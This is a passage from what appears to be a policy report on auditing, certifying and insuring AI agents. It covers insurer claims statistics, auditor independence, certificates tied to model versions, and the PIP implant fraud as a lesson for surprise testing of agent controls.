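| ISO/IEC 42001 | Records of how the firm manages AI | A certifier that the firm pays | It can lose its certificate |
| AIUC-1 | Tests of the agent, plus records | An auditor that the firm pays | It can lose its certificate and may find insurance harder to get |

### What an insurer can learn from claims

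AIUC expects companies to follow its standard because insurers will reward them for it. Demand for separate AI cover may grow because insurers using standard US liability forms have been able to exclude generative AI since January 2026.

Insurance can reward partial improvement, whereas certification is pass or fail. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $200,000 loss, for an expected annual loss of $10,000. If payment caps halve that chance, the insurer can cut the annual premium by up to $5,000, and a company will install the caps if they cost less than the discount. But to set the right discount, the insurer has to know how much the caps reduce the risk.

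Claims data will take a long time to provide that knowledge. If 200 insured agents produce ten claims in a year, the true annual claim rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9.2%. To show that certification cuts the rate from 5% to 2.5%, an insurer would need to follow about 900 certified and 900 uncertified agents for a year. Even then, careful companies may be more likely to seek certificates, which would make certification look more effective than it is. An insurer that covers only certified agents would have no uncertified agents to compare them with.

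Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones when many agents share a model. If 60 of those 200 agents ran on the same model, one bad update could produce 60 claims in a week after years with few or none. Common incident categories would help insurers pool their data but would not solve this problem.

AIUC has mixed incentives. If it pays claims itself, it loses money when its standard is too weak. But an easier standard attracts more customers, and AIUC has more reason to set one if it earns commission while other insurers pay the claims.

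### When the audited company pays the auditor

An auditor that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. The best evidence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

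For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some readings. They later paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each one helped. Smoke is also easier to measure than an agent's judgment. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than anyone has for AI audits. A regulator could copy the method by charging firms a levy and choosing their auditors.

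Relman Colfax had some of the same protection in its work on Upstart because a private agreement barred its fee from depending on its findings. The EU AI Act avoids the risk of an outside auditor favoring its client only because it lets credit-scoring providers assess themselves.

### Certificates that outlive the model

If a supplier updates the lender's model every month and the tester returns every three months, the lender's customers deal with a tested version for about one month in three. A certificate should therefore name the model version, the agent's instructions and its tools, and lapse when any of them changes significantly. The lender would then repeat a short set of critical tests after each update and leave the full audit for larger changes. Someone still has to define "significantly", and the rule would fail if a supplier changed the model without telling the lender.

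### Good records and a bad product

From about 2001, the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the company's quality system and visited regularly, but it announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. French government inspectors found it in 2010, after surgeons had reported that an unusually high number of implants were rupturing.

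A lender could deceive an auditor of its AI agent in much the same way, by having loan officers review every payment only during audit week. An audit can also mislead without anyone intending fraud. Citigroup's traders repeatedly changed a trading limit without the approval its policy required, and an auditor who read only the policy would have missed this.

The EU responded to the PIP scandal by requiring certifiers to make unannounced visits to makers of medical devices at least once every five years. That is far too rare for an AI agent. Suppose a lender's payment cap is switched off 10% of the time. Four surprise tests a year would have a 34% chance of finding it off at least once, and twelve would have a 72% chance. A cap is easy to test automatically, so the auditor could submit a payment above the cap at a random time every week.

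Supervisors could also demand raw logs and choose which cases to examine, because a lender that selects 50 files for an auditor may select its 50 best. There is some evidence from accounting that this kind of access improves audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, only some of whom the US audit regulator could inspect. Those open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and warned more often that a client might fail. Anthropic's experience is also encouraging, since it found records of a fourth break-in while gathering material for an outside evaluator. The supervisor would need staff who could understand the logs and would have to protect the private customer data in them.

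Making auditors liable for negligent work would give them a reason to be strict, but the PIP case suggests that holding them liable is slow and uncertain. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, although they had to act on signs of a problem. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim against the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. French appeal courts found it negligent in 2021, eleven years after inspectors found the silicone. A law on AI auditors would therefore have to state what they must test, because a court can't easily hold them responsible for skipping a test that nobody required.
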